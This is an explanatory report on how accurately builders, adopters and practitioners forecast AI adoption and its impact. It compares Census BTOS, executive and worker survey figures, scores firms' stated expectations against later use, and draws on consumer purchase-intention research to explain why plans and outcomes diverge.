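# How Reliable Are Industry Insiders' Forecasts of AI Adoption and Impact?

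## Who counts as an insider, and how is a forecast of AI adoption checked?

Forecasts of AI adoption predict how many firms and people will use artificial intelligence (AI), how much they will use it, and how that use will affect output and jobs. Governments, investors and employers plan around these forecasts, many of which come from insiders. An insider is someone whose job gives them direct knowledge of an industry, and usually a stake in it. Insiders can be builders, adopters or practitioners. Builders lead or work for companies that develop AI systems. Adopters are managers who decide or report on AI use at firms that do not develop AI, such as the finance director of a supermarket chain. Practitioners, such as programmers and radiologists, do the work that AI may change.

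The case for asking insiders is that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They argue that nobody, whether technologist, AI company or professional forecaster, knows enough to predict what AI will do in every part of the economy. Some people know their own part, so a researcher can ask each of them about it and combine the answers. How well this works depends on what each kind of insider can observe and what each gains from being believed.

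### What insiders see and what they stand to gain

Builders see systems before release, the results of internal tests and the logs of what customers type, but not the customer's workplace. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of American workers with measures that rely on such logs, and finds that the log-based measures tend to classify conversations as generic activities common to many occupations. A builder may therefore know that people edit a lot of text with a chatbot without knowing whose jobs have changed. Builders also have a large, direct stake in their forecasts, because revenue and investment both depend on an expectation of wide use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) records that in October 2025 employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could sell their shares at a price that valued the firm at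 $500 billion. Builders also have some power to make their forecasts come true, since they decide what to build and what to charge for it.

Adopters see budgets, contracts and hiring plans, and they often make the decisions they are forecasting. They have a less complete view of daily use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that when Census Bureau staff tested draft questions about AI on businesses, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen suggests that adopters' incentives may also have changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, firms worried about security, and managers may have hesitated to admit to using it. More recently, senior leaders may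 feel pressure to present AI use as a drive for efficiency.

Practitioners know which parts of a task AI handles well, how often it fails and how long its work takes to check. They rarely know why their employer hires or dismisses people, so Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, considers surveys of workers a poor source on that question. He adds that some workers use AI inside specialized software without realizing it. Practitioners have their pay, their jobs and the standing of their profession at stake, which usually gives them a reason to doubt that AI can replace them, though a programmer who sells AI skills has the opposite reason.

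### Capability, adoption, intensity and impact

A statement such as "AI will transform accounting" can be a forecast of four different things. Capability is what an AI system can do, for instance on a test. The adoption rate is the share of firms or people that use AI at all, under a stated definition of use. Intensity of use is how much these adopters use AI, for example the share of their working hours in which it assists them. Impact is the effect of that use on output, profits, wages or employment.

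An invented case shows how a forecast can be right about the technology and badly wrong about jobs. In 2024 a builder of AI systems predicts that within two years a system will process supplier invoices as accurately as a trained clerk, and that firms will then employ a third fewer invoice clerks. By 2026 the system is as accurate as the clerks, but only 40% of firms have bought it. Assume all firms are the same size. In the firms that bought it, clerks use the system for half of their hours and spend the rest on disputed bills and telephone calls. Work that used to take an hour takes 45 minutes with the system, including checking, so it saves a quarter of the time. The saving across all invoice clerks is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 5% of their hours. Managers dismiss nobody and use the saved hours to clear overdue accounts. Even if every saved hour had become a job cut, firms would have employed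 only 5% fewer clerks, not a third fewer.

Real figures narrow in the same way. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* covers generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work. Using it took up 5.3% of all work hours and saved 2.1%. If users work average hours, that 5.3% amounts to about 13% of their own work time, or about five hours in a 40-hour week.

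Impact is also the hardest of the four to check. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the second round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Most of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* also reported no effect so far. Goldschlag warns that such self-assessments will become less useful over time. A firm that has used AI for years has also retrained staff and bought other software, and its managers can no longer tell which change had which effect. Job counts from outside the firm are also inconclusive, because employment in an occupation can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

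### Why adoption has no single number

Adoption is harder to check than it looks, because estimates for the same country and months differ several-fold. Most of the American evidence comes from three surveys.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) goes to about 1.2 million employer firms in rotating panels of 200,000, one panel every two weeks. Each firm counts equally, and Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The headline rate of AI use therefore mostly reflects small businesses. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census figures, lists that rate as 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

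The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty polls senior executives. Its staff recruit them by telephone, verify their identities and don't pay them. The bank weights each answer by the firm's headcount, so the result approximates the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. A company with 10,000 employees adds all 10,000 to the total even if only one team uses AI.

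The Harvard tracker's data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the researchers estimate hours by asking people on how many workdays in the past week they used generative AI and for how long on those days. People answer the second question by choosing a band, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, so the hours figure is an estimate based on rough recollection.

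| Measure (United States) | What it counts | Late 2025 | Newest in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (mid-November) | 23.2% (late August); 25.0% (1 November) | Kent Applied |
| Executive survey | Share of workforce at firms that use AI | 78% (November) | – | Allen |
| Worker survey, users | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.7% (November) | 40.5% (August) | Allen; Harvard University |
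| Worker survey, hours | Share of all work hours spent using generative AI | – | 5.3% (August) | Harvard University |

The widest gap is between the two surveys of firms. Allen attributes much of it to sampling and weighting, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 27.4% of the executive sample, and large firms use AI most. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%. That accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, which suggests that sampling and weighting explain less of the gap than they seem to. Respondents who didn't know whether their firms used AI can't account for the rest. Some 10 to 11% of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, and even if all their firms had used AI, the unweighted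 rate would have been only about 29%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how people understand the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Even the broader question may capture less AI use than other surveys do. The main European survey lists eight specific AI technologies, and the European pattern would imply an American rate of at least 34%, twice what the new question found. The executive survey also distinguished particular uses, such as text generation and visual content creation, and a list may remind managers of uses that a general question would not.

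Consultancy surveys find even higher adoption rates. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that nearly nine in ten respondents to the 2026 round of McKinsey's annual survey reported regular AI use in at least one business function. According to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, the sample had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of them at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. The survey counts respondents rather than firms, and a respondent can answer yes if a single department uses AI regularly. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the BTOS rate averaged 40.7% even among American firms with 250 or more employees in the surveys up to early October 2026, so size alone does not explain McKinsey's result. People interested in AI are probably also more willing to fill in a questionnaire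 about it, and Bonney and colleagues class an earlier McKinsey round among unrepresentative samples. The impact reported in the McKinsey survey is modest despite the high adoption, with 37% of respondents attributing any of their organization's profit to AI.

Payment records don't depend on how a question is worded, but they have other limits. Benaich reports that 55.9% of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure excludes the use of free tools and covers only firms that chose to be Ramp customers.

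The BTOS is the best yardstick for a forecast about American firms in general, but its question has changed over time. In October 2026 an executive order led the Census Bureau to reword it once more, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The adoption rate barely moved, from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The share of "do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established a link with the new name.

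### How to score a forecast

A judge can score a forecast only against a measure agreed with the forecaster beforehand. Suppose an adopter predicted in September 2025 that the BTOS rate would be 12% by the end of the year. That forecast would have been roughly two points too high by the old question, which stood at about 10% when the Census Bureau retired it, and six points too low by the new one, which stood at 18%. A single reading can also mislead. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the Harvard tracker showed 45.2% of workers using generative AI in May 2026. The August figure was 40.5%. A forecast of 43% would have been too low in May and too high in August, and two waves are not enough to tell whether use fell or the samples differed.

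Once the measure is fixed, a forecast can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the example below, an invented panel of managers forecasts an adoption rate four times, each time six months ahead. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Round | Latest known rate | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Absolute error | Absolute error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
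| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 15 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 18 | +2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 | 22 | +1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | | | +1 | 1.5 | 3 |

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. Its average is the bias, and here the panel's forecasts were one point too high on average. Signed errors can cancel, so a forecaster who is ten points too high and then ten too low has no bias but is still of little use. The absolute error ignores the sign, so its average shows the typical size of a miss, which here is 1.5 points.

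We need to know how hard the task was to judge whether an error of 1.5 points is good. The minimum standard is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the latest value will persist. It missed by three points on average, so the panel's improvement is 1 − 1.5/3, or 50%. An improvement of zero would mean that the managers' forecasts were no more accurate than repeating the last published figure, and a negative value would mean that they were less accurate. When adoption is rising steadily, this standard is easy to beat, since predicting a modest rise will usually be enough.

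A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches the outcomes, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the managers had put a range of 1.5 points either side of each forecast and called it 80% certain, only two of the four outcomes would have fallen inside, which points to overconfidence. But four cases are weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated panel with independent errors would do at least that badly almost one time in five. Checking calibration therefore takes many forecasts with probabilities attached. Executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed already give such probabilities for their own firms' sales and employment, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts about AI in repeated surveys.

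Adopters' forecasts can be checked with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which asks firms about their current AI use and the use they expect in the next six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has since compared such expectations with the adoption measured later, and TechInformed reports that firms' predictions had become more accurate by late 2025.

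## Do firms that say they will adopt AI go on to do it?

The BTOS is an intention survey: since September 2023, the Census Bureau has used it to ask firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The survey also asks about use in the past two weeks, so the answers given half a year later show how much adoption followed.

The two questions match closely but not exactly, because the one about expected use covers six months and the one about current use covers only two weeks. If a firm tries AI in the second month and gives it up in the fourth, its manager was right to say yes, but the firm counts as a non-user at the end of the six months. Expected use should therefore be slightly higher than later use, even if every manager predicts their own firm's decisions perfectly.

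### Expected and actual use

The most direct test of these answers is *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. It compares the expectations that firms reported from 2023 onward with the rate of AI use six months later. According to the bureau's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, businesses predicted their future use to within 2 percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

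AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly grew faster, and has recently stayed close to expectations. Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve. They think managers may be getting better at judging where AI is useful to their business, but they want a longer data series before treating that as confirmed.

TechInformed reports that at the start of the series, in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. For the end of the series, it reports that just over 20% of firms in the fourth quarter of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

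The growth rates for 2023 do not match those implied by the adoption rates that the Census Bureau's own researchers published. Bonney and colleagues report that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 6.3% expected to use it within six months, an increase of 70%. By late February 2024 the rate was 5.4%, an increase of 46%. Different ways of averaging the surveys may explain the discrepancy. The safer conclusion is that firms expected more growth than occurred, which is true on both sets of figures.

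The short period of faster growth is also hard to find in other published readings of the survey. Allen notes that around 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that about that share were using it by the end of June. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, puts the share intending to use AI at 11% by April 2025, and about 10% were using it that autumn. If adoption did exceed expectations, the gap was probably small nationally or came mostly from particular industries.

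### How good is a miss of two points?

How much a 2-point error matters depends on how many firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) gives a rate of 3.9% for late October and early November 2023. A forecast of 5.9%, 2 points too high, would have overstated the number of firms using AI by about half. At a rate of 21%, a 2-point error misstates the number by only about a tenth.

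The no-change forecast is a better standard because it shows how much movement there was to predict. Published figures allow the comparison for four dates. The two earliest use the rates in Bonney and colleagues. The outcome for September 2024, about 5.7%, is inferred from Allen's statement that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. For April 2025, the starting figures are Malik's and the outcome comes from the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), which also gives the expectation for late 2025. The actual rates for late 2025 and mid-2026 are averages of four surveys in the table kept by Kent Applied. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

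| When firms answered | Use at the time | Expected within six months | Use about six months later | Signed error of expectation | Absolute error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 | +0.9 | 1.7 |
| Late February 2024 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.7 | +0.9 | 0.3 |
| April 2025 | 7 | 11 | 10 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| November–December 2025 | 17.5 | 21 | 20.9 | +0.1 | 3.4 |
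| Average | | | | +0.7 | 2.1 |

All four expectations were too high, by an average of 0.7 points. The no-change forecast missed by an average of 2.1 points, so the firms' expectations had about two-thirds less error. Some of the upward bias may arise because the expectations cover use over six months, while the figures for actual use cover only two weeks. The calculation is rough because several inputs are rounded to whole numbers and the two earliest rows rely partly on single surveys.

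In February 2024 the firms did worse than a no-change forecast, which simply repeats the latest figure. They expected adoption to rise by 1.2 points, and it rose by about 0.3. Adoption was nearly flat at the time. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits two straight lines to the BTOS series and finds that use was rising by 1.2 points a year until late August 2024 and by 4.4 points a year afterward. At those rates, a no-change forecast would miss by about 0.6 points over six months in the slow period and by 2.2 in the fast one. Much of the firms' advantage in the table therefore comes from the later dates, when any forecast of a moderate rise would have beaten the no-change forecast.

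There is some evidence that firms' answers reflect more than a habit of predicting a rise. The two smallest expected increases in the table, 1.2 and 2.6 points, came before the two smallest actual increases. Goldschlag also shifted the expectation series forward by six months, compared it with actual use, and found that expectations had turned first. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old path, and actual use began to rise more quickly at the start of 2025. A trend line drawn in August 2024 could not have shown that later acceleration. But Poleg's lines put the acceleration of actual use in late August 2024. If that date is right, expectations and use turned at about the same time, and the firms gave no advance warning. Poleg describes the breakpoint as exploratory, but a single disputed turning point is still weak evidence that firms can predict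 the next one.

Firms surveyed in spring 2026 seem to have underestimated how many of them would be using AI by the autumn. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI in the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, and that no more than about 23% expected to use it in any survey of the preceding months. Kent Applied's table shows actual use at 24.2% in mid-October and 25.0% at the start of November. The expectation was too low by about one percentage point or more, though a forecast of no change would have been too low by more than four. This round came after the period that Highfill and Samuels could check, and it makes a steady improvement in accuracy look less certain.

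Scoring the forecast also depends on using the right deadline. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts expected use within six months at 22%, based on answers from November 2025 to January 2026, but a poster for the paper dates the 22% to fall 2026. Actual use averaged 21.1% from mid-May to late July, about a point below the forecast, and was 24.6% in early October, more than two points above it. The summer figure is the right comparison because the firms were answering about the next six months.

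### Finance firms erred in both directions

National totals are the easiest to forecast, because industries that expect too much can offset others that expect too little. In the latest comparison, according to TechInformed, AI use still grew faster than firms had expected in two sectors, finance and insurance and professional services. In Goldschlag's figures from November 2025, both sectors expected a rise of only about 3 percentage points in six months, while manufacturing and wholesale trade expected 5 to 6.

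Finance and insurance firms had earlier made the opposite mistake, expecting growth sooner than it came. Bonney and colleagues report that 6.9% of these firms used AI in the winter of 2023–24, and that the sector expected the rate to reach 10.2% within six months. Allen finds that use in the sector grew by 9.3 points, or 127%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it rose from about 7.3% to nearly 17%. Almost none of the increase that the sector had expected by September 2024 had therefore happened on time.

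Part of the variation between industries is sampling noise. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's current or expected rate at about 1 to 3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 to 4.2 points, so a sector's forecast could appear to miss by three points even if its managers judged correctly. Averaging several surveys reduces this noise. Still, a national forecast's accuracy to within a point is weak evidence that the forecast for a single sector, such as insurance, is reliable.

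### What the reworded question did to the test

In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its questions about current and expected AI use from production to any business function, so many earlier forecasts can't be checked against a comparable outcome. When the old wording was last in use, about 10% of firms used AI and 14% expected to within six months. Six months later, in spring 2026, about 19% of firms answered yes to the broader question about current use.

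The firms' 14% forecast can't be compared directly with the 19% result, because the survey's new wording by itself raised measured use from about 10% to 17.3%. Without a correction, the forecast looks five points too low. Adding the 7.3-point increase brings it to 21.3%, about two points too high, while scaling it up in proportion brings it to 24%, five points too high. The survey data don't show which correction is better, and no single correction would suit every industry. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the wording changed.

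The change in wording also makes it less clear that firms have learned to predict their own adoption. In autumn 2025, expected use was 40% higher than current use under the old wording, but only 20% higher under the new wording a few weeks later. A likely reason is that some firms planning to use AI in production already used it for marketing or accounts, so the broader question counted them as current users. Managers are unlikely to have become so much more cautious in a few weeks. A firm that already uses AI only has to keep using it for its forecast to come true, so the new question is easier to answer correctly. This may partly explain why forecasts from late 2025 closely matched actual use in mid-2026, the only full comparison under the new wording that Highfill and Samuels had.

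The measured rate hardly changed after the switch to "Super Intelligence", which Willison dates to surveys sent out from October 19, 2026, so this break looks much less serious than the one in 2025. But the expectations that firms reported between late April and mid-October 2026 all have to be scored against answers to a question the firms had not seen when they made their forecasts. If the new name led some users to answer "do not know", actual use is higher than measured, and firms in spring 2026 underestimated it by more than the figures show.

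Almost all of this evidence is American. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers firms' current use of AI, their planned investment, the share of staff they expect to use it, and the workforce changes they expect by 2030. It appeared in October 2026, so it is too early to check whether firms did what they planned. A later survey could show how often they did if the department repeats the questions in the same words.

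### Did the firms that planned to adopt actually do so?

A national total can be right even if most firms were wrong about themselves, because firms that adopted AI without planning to can offset firms that planned to adopt it and didn't. In *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Garcia Luna (2026) infers from the closeness of planned and actual use that firms are likely following through on their intentions. That may be true, but national totals can't establish it.

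Bonney and colleagues cross-tabulated firms' current and expected AI use for the winter of 2023–24, which shows how much room there is for offsetting errors. Only 2.8% of all firms were non-users that expected to start, while 14.0% were non-users that were unsure whether they would. About half of the firms that expected to be using AI already were, so they were predicting only that they would continue.

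The table below shows those shares as numbers per 1,000 firms, along with two hypothetical scenarios for what happened next. Both end with 57 firms using AI, roughly the actual rate in September 2024.

| Position in winter 2023–24 | Firms | Using AI later, account A | Using AI later, account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI, expected to continue | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Used AI, expected to stop or unsure | 16 | 0 | 10 |
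| Did not use AI, expected to start | 28 | 23 | 3 |
| Did not use AI, unsure | 140 | 0 | 7 |
| Did not use AI, expected not to | 674 | 0 | 3 |
| Did not know whether they used AI | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57 | 57 |

In account A, 23 of the 28 planners adopted AI, a hit rate of 82%. In account B, only three did, a hit rate of 11%, and adoption by firms that had been unsure or had ruled AI out made up much of the difference. Both accounts would produce the same BTOS totals, so the totals can't show how many planners followed through. This would be true even if use had reached exactly the expected 65 firms per 1,000, because different mixes of firms could produce that total too.

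The true hit rate probably lies between these accounts, but the size of the undecided group suggests that unplanned adoption matters. If one in ten of the undecided non-users had started using AI, they would have added 14 firms per 1,000, as many as if half of the planners had gone ahead. A forecast that counts only yes answers in effect treats every undecided firm as a no. In the surveys that Malik examined, which run to April 2025, the share of firms unsure whether they would be using AI in six months stayed at around 20%.

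Firms can also stop using AI. In the same winter, 14.5% of current users expected not to be using it six months later, and another 17.6% did not know. A three-point rise in the share of firms using AI might therefore reflect three new adopters per hundred firms, or five new adopters and two firms that stopped. The difference matters a great deal to a software supplier because it affects how many customers the supplier can win and how many it may lose.

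Finding out whether firms follow through requires tracking the same firms over time, and the BTOS is suited to this. Each firm in the sample receives a questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, so its third arrives 24 weeks after its first, near the end of the six months the first one asked about. A researcher with access to the individual answers could count how many of the non-users that said they would adopt AI had done so by then. Highfill and Samuels compare totals and industry figures instead, so their average error of under 2 points does not measure the share of firms that followed through.

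Even a matched study would be missing many firms' answers. The response rate to the AI questions was about 16% in the winter of 2023–24 and around 10% two years later, and the study could use only firms that replied at both the start and end of the six months. Firms that had bought an AI system by then might be more willing to reply than firms that had planned to but hadn't, which would make the measured hit rate too high.

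## Why do stated intentions differ from what people later do?

Consumer researchers have long had data on both what each respondent planned and what that respondent later did, which published comparisons of the BTOS lack. Most of this work covers cars, appliances and other household goods, so its numbers don't apply directly to firms that buy software, though the causes of error may be similar.

### From plans to probabilities

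In July 1964, the US Census Bureau asked households whether they intended to buy a car. Interviewers then returned to about 800 of them, mostly within days, and asked how likely it was that someone in the family would buy one in the next 6, 12 or 24 months. Households answered on a scale from 0 (no chance or almost none) to 10 (practically certain), with odds beside each step. In January 1965, interviewers came back to find out who had bought a car. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, compared both sets of answers with the purchases. The table groups the households in his car analysis by their answers.

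| Answer in July 1964 | Households | Purchases by January 1965 | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan to buy, zero probability for all three periods | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| No plan to buy, some probability above zero | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Would or might buy within a year, or did not know | 95 | 35 | 37% |
| Total | 395 | 67 | 17% |

A survey of plans would have combined the first two groups, although one bought cars at more than four times the rate of the other. Together, the two groups made nearly half of all purchases. If households that answered "don't know" are also counted as having no plan, households without a plan made 42 of the 67 purchases. The BTOS totals cannot show this kind of unplanned adoption.

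The undecided households behaved more like those that planned to buy a car than like those that had ruled it out. About 27% of those unsure of their six-month plans bought one, compared with 11% of those that said no. If undecided firms resemble undecided households, a forecast that counts only firms that answer yes will miss many future AI users.

Stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation between households in car purchases as stated plans did. Once Juster accounted for the probabilities, the plans added nothing. The improvement was smaller for appliances, where plans still added some information.

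Asking for probabilities did not remove the bias. Households put their chance of buying a car within six months at 12% on average, but 17% bought one, even though a strike had cut the supply of new cars. The wording of the scale also affected answers. In an earlier trial in a Detroit suburb, answers clustered at the midpoint when it was the only step labeled with a number ("50-50"). The clustering disappeared when the researchers gave odds for every step.

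### How much can a truthful yes or no reveal?

Even when respondents judge their own chances perfectly, the share who answer yes can be far from the share who later act. Manski derives how large this gap can be in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (working paper 1989, journal article 1990). In an AI version of the argument, a manager knows the true probability that the firm will adopt AI within six months. If the survey allows only yes or no, the manager gives the likelier answer, which is yes when the probability is above one half.

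1. Every firm that says yes has a probability between 50% and 100%. Between half and all of these firms will therefore adopt.
2. Every firm that says no has a probability between 0% and 50%, so between none and half of these will adopt.
3. If *q* is the share of firms saying yes, realized uptake must lie between *q*/2 and *q* + (1 − *q*)/2.

Suppose 20% of firms say they will adopt AI. At the lower limit, half of those firms adopt it and no others do, so adoption is 10%. At the upper limit, all of them adopt it, along with half of the remaining 80%, so adoption is 60%. The survey narrows the adoption rate to a 50-point range, and the range is equally wide whatever share of firms says yes.

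Actual uptake depends largely on the firms that said no. Suppose 20% of firms say they will adopt, and each of them has a 70% chance of doing so. If the other firms each have a 10% chance, uptake will be about 22% (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10). If they each have a 30% chance, it will be about 38%. The managers answered correctly in both cases, because only the firms that said yes were more likely than not to adopt. When few firms say yes, uptake can exceed the yes share by more than it can fall below it. In this example, it could be up to 40 points higher or 10 points lower.

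The range holds only under strong assumptions. Managers must know the actual probability of adoption, not just have a sincere opinion about it. They must also regard a mistaken yes and a mistaken no as equally bad. If they feared looking foolish and said yes only when adoption was at least 80% likely, the same 20% answering yes would be compatible with an adoption rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The firms that answer must also be a random sample of those the forecast covers.

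Finally, firms' reasons for adopting or not adopting must be largely independent of one another. Suppose every firm has a 30% chance of adopting, so they all say no and the range runs from 0% to 50%. If each firm has separate reasons, about 30% adopt. But if all of them are waiting to see whether one supplier halves its price, either every firm adopts or none does. Universal adoption would be far outside the range, even though no manager misjudged anything. A smaller shared shock, such as a much better AI model that many firms can buy at once, can also push adoption outside the range. An outcome outside the range could therefore reflect either poor judgment or a shock that hit everyone.

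Manski tested the limits on Americans who had finished high school in 1972. In autumn 1973 they said what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses and 33% actually were, which is within the limits of 22% and 72%. For vocational courses, 17% expected to be taking them but only 5% were, which is below the lower limit of 9%. Manski saw no obvious common shock that could explain the shortfall, so this looks like a real failure of prediction.

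Firms forecast their AI use in late 2025 much more accurately than the limits require. They predicted 21%, for which the limits allow an outcome anywhere from 10.5% to 60.5%, and the actual figure was 20.9%. The share saying yes can differ most from the outcome when many respondents are about as likely to act as not. Many of these firms already used AI, and those firms were probably not so evenly balanced.

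Asking respondents for probabilities avoids most of the problem. Under the same assumptions, the average answer is the forecast, and in the example above it would have distinguished 22% from 38%. A "don't know" option helps less, because its value depends on what respondents mean by it. Suppose 20% say yes, 20% don't know and 60% say no. If "don't know" always meant a probability between 30% and 70%, uptake would lie between 20% and 52%. If the researcher doesn't know what it means, the range is 10% to 70%. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, by Das, Dominitz and van Soest, extends Manski's reasoning to questions with several ordered answers.

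### Why a correction learned on cars may not fit AI

Stated intentions predict some purchases better than others. A meta-analysis by Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, the 2007 version of their 1997 paper *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, found that intentions track purchases more closely for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short horizons than over long ones.

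For existing products, purchase intentions can predict sales better than past trends do. Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combined forecasts based on intentions had errors about a third lower than extrapolations of past sales. Intentions are less reliable for new products. In three field studies for a doctoral dissertation, Alexander (2008) found that consumers followed through less often on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and the difference grew over time. Buyers of improved versions were also more likely to have made a concrete plan for the purchase.

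A firm's plan to renew an AI subscription deserves more trust than a first-time buyer's plan for next year, because the first firm already uses the product, though both plans count as a yes. The BTOS asks about the next six months, and this fairly short horizon helps make the answers more reliable.

Market researchers rarely take stated intentions at face value. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) describes the usual question, which offers five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Researchers multiply the share of people giving each answer by a conversion rate, the proportion of earlier respondents with that answer who went on to buy. They get these rates from what *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) calls a calibration sample, a group of people whose intentions and later purchases are both on record.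 The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Conversion rate | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 10% | 60% | 6.0 points |
| Probably will buy | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| May or may not buy | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Probably will not buy | 25% | 4% | 1.0 point |
| Definitely will not buy | 15% | 0% | 0.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 15.0 points |

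The top two answers add up to 30%, and scaling halves that to 15%. The 15% forecast depends on new buyers behaving like those in the calibration sample. If the top two groups follow through half as often because the product is unfamiliar, the correct forecast is 9.5%. If the three more doubtful groups buy at twice the old rate, it is 19%. Both errors are plausible for AI, because first-time users may give up on it and software suppliers may add it to programs that reluctant firms already use.

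Even for ordinary goods, the relationship between stated intentions and purchases varies by product type. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found that purchases of durable goods rose linearly with stated intention, whereas for branded packaged goods the relationship changed at a threshold. AI subscriptions resemble neither type, so neither relationship obviously applies to them.

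Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, point out that genuinely new products are the most likely to lack a suitable predecessor. In their study, other technologies were only a loose guide for forecasting. They predicted the ownership of each of 65 consumer technologies from the other 64, using people's ratings of qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. These predictions were off by 12.0 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 14.4 points for predictions based on the technology's age alone.

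Halving the firms' 21% forecast from late 2025 would also have turned a nearly exact prediction into one about ten points too low. Because so many of those firms already used AI, any discount for failed plans should apply mainly to the firms that expected to start using it.

### What pushes a forecast too high or too low

Stating an intention is easy, whereas adoption takes money, staff time and often somebody else's approval. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites decades of research finding that what people do differs more from what they say when the behaviour is costly. Morwitz gives the example of a person who plans to buy a car and then loses a job or has to pay for a major house repair. A manager can likewise lose a budget or fail to persuade the legal department. Sun and Morwitz add that buyers may underestimate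 how much effort it takes to find the right product. These obstacles make forecasts too high. Some only delay adoption, so a company that hasn't adopted a product as planned after six months may still do so within twelve.

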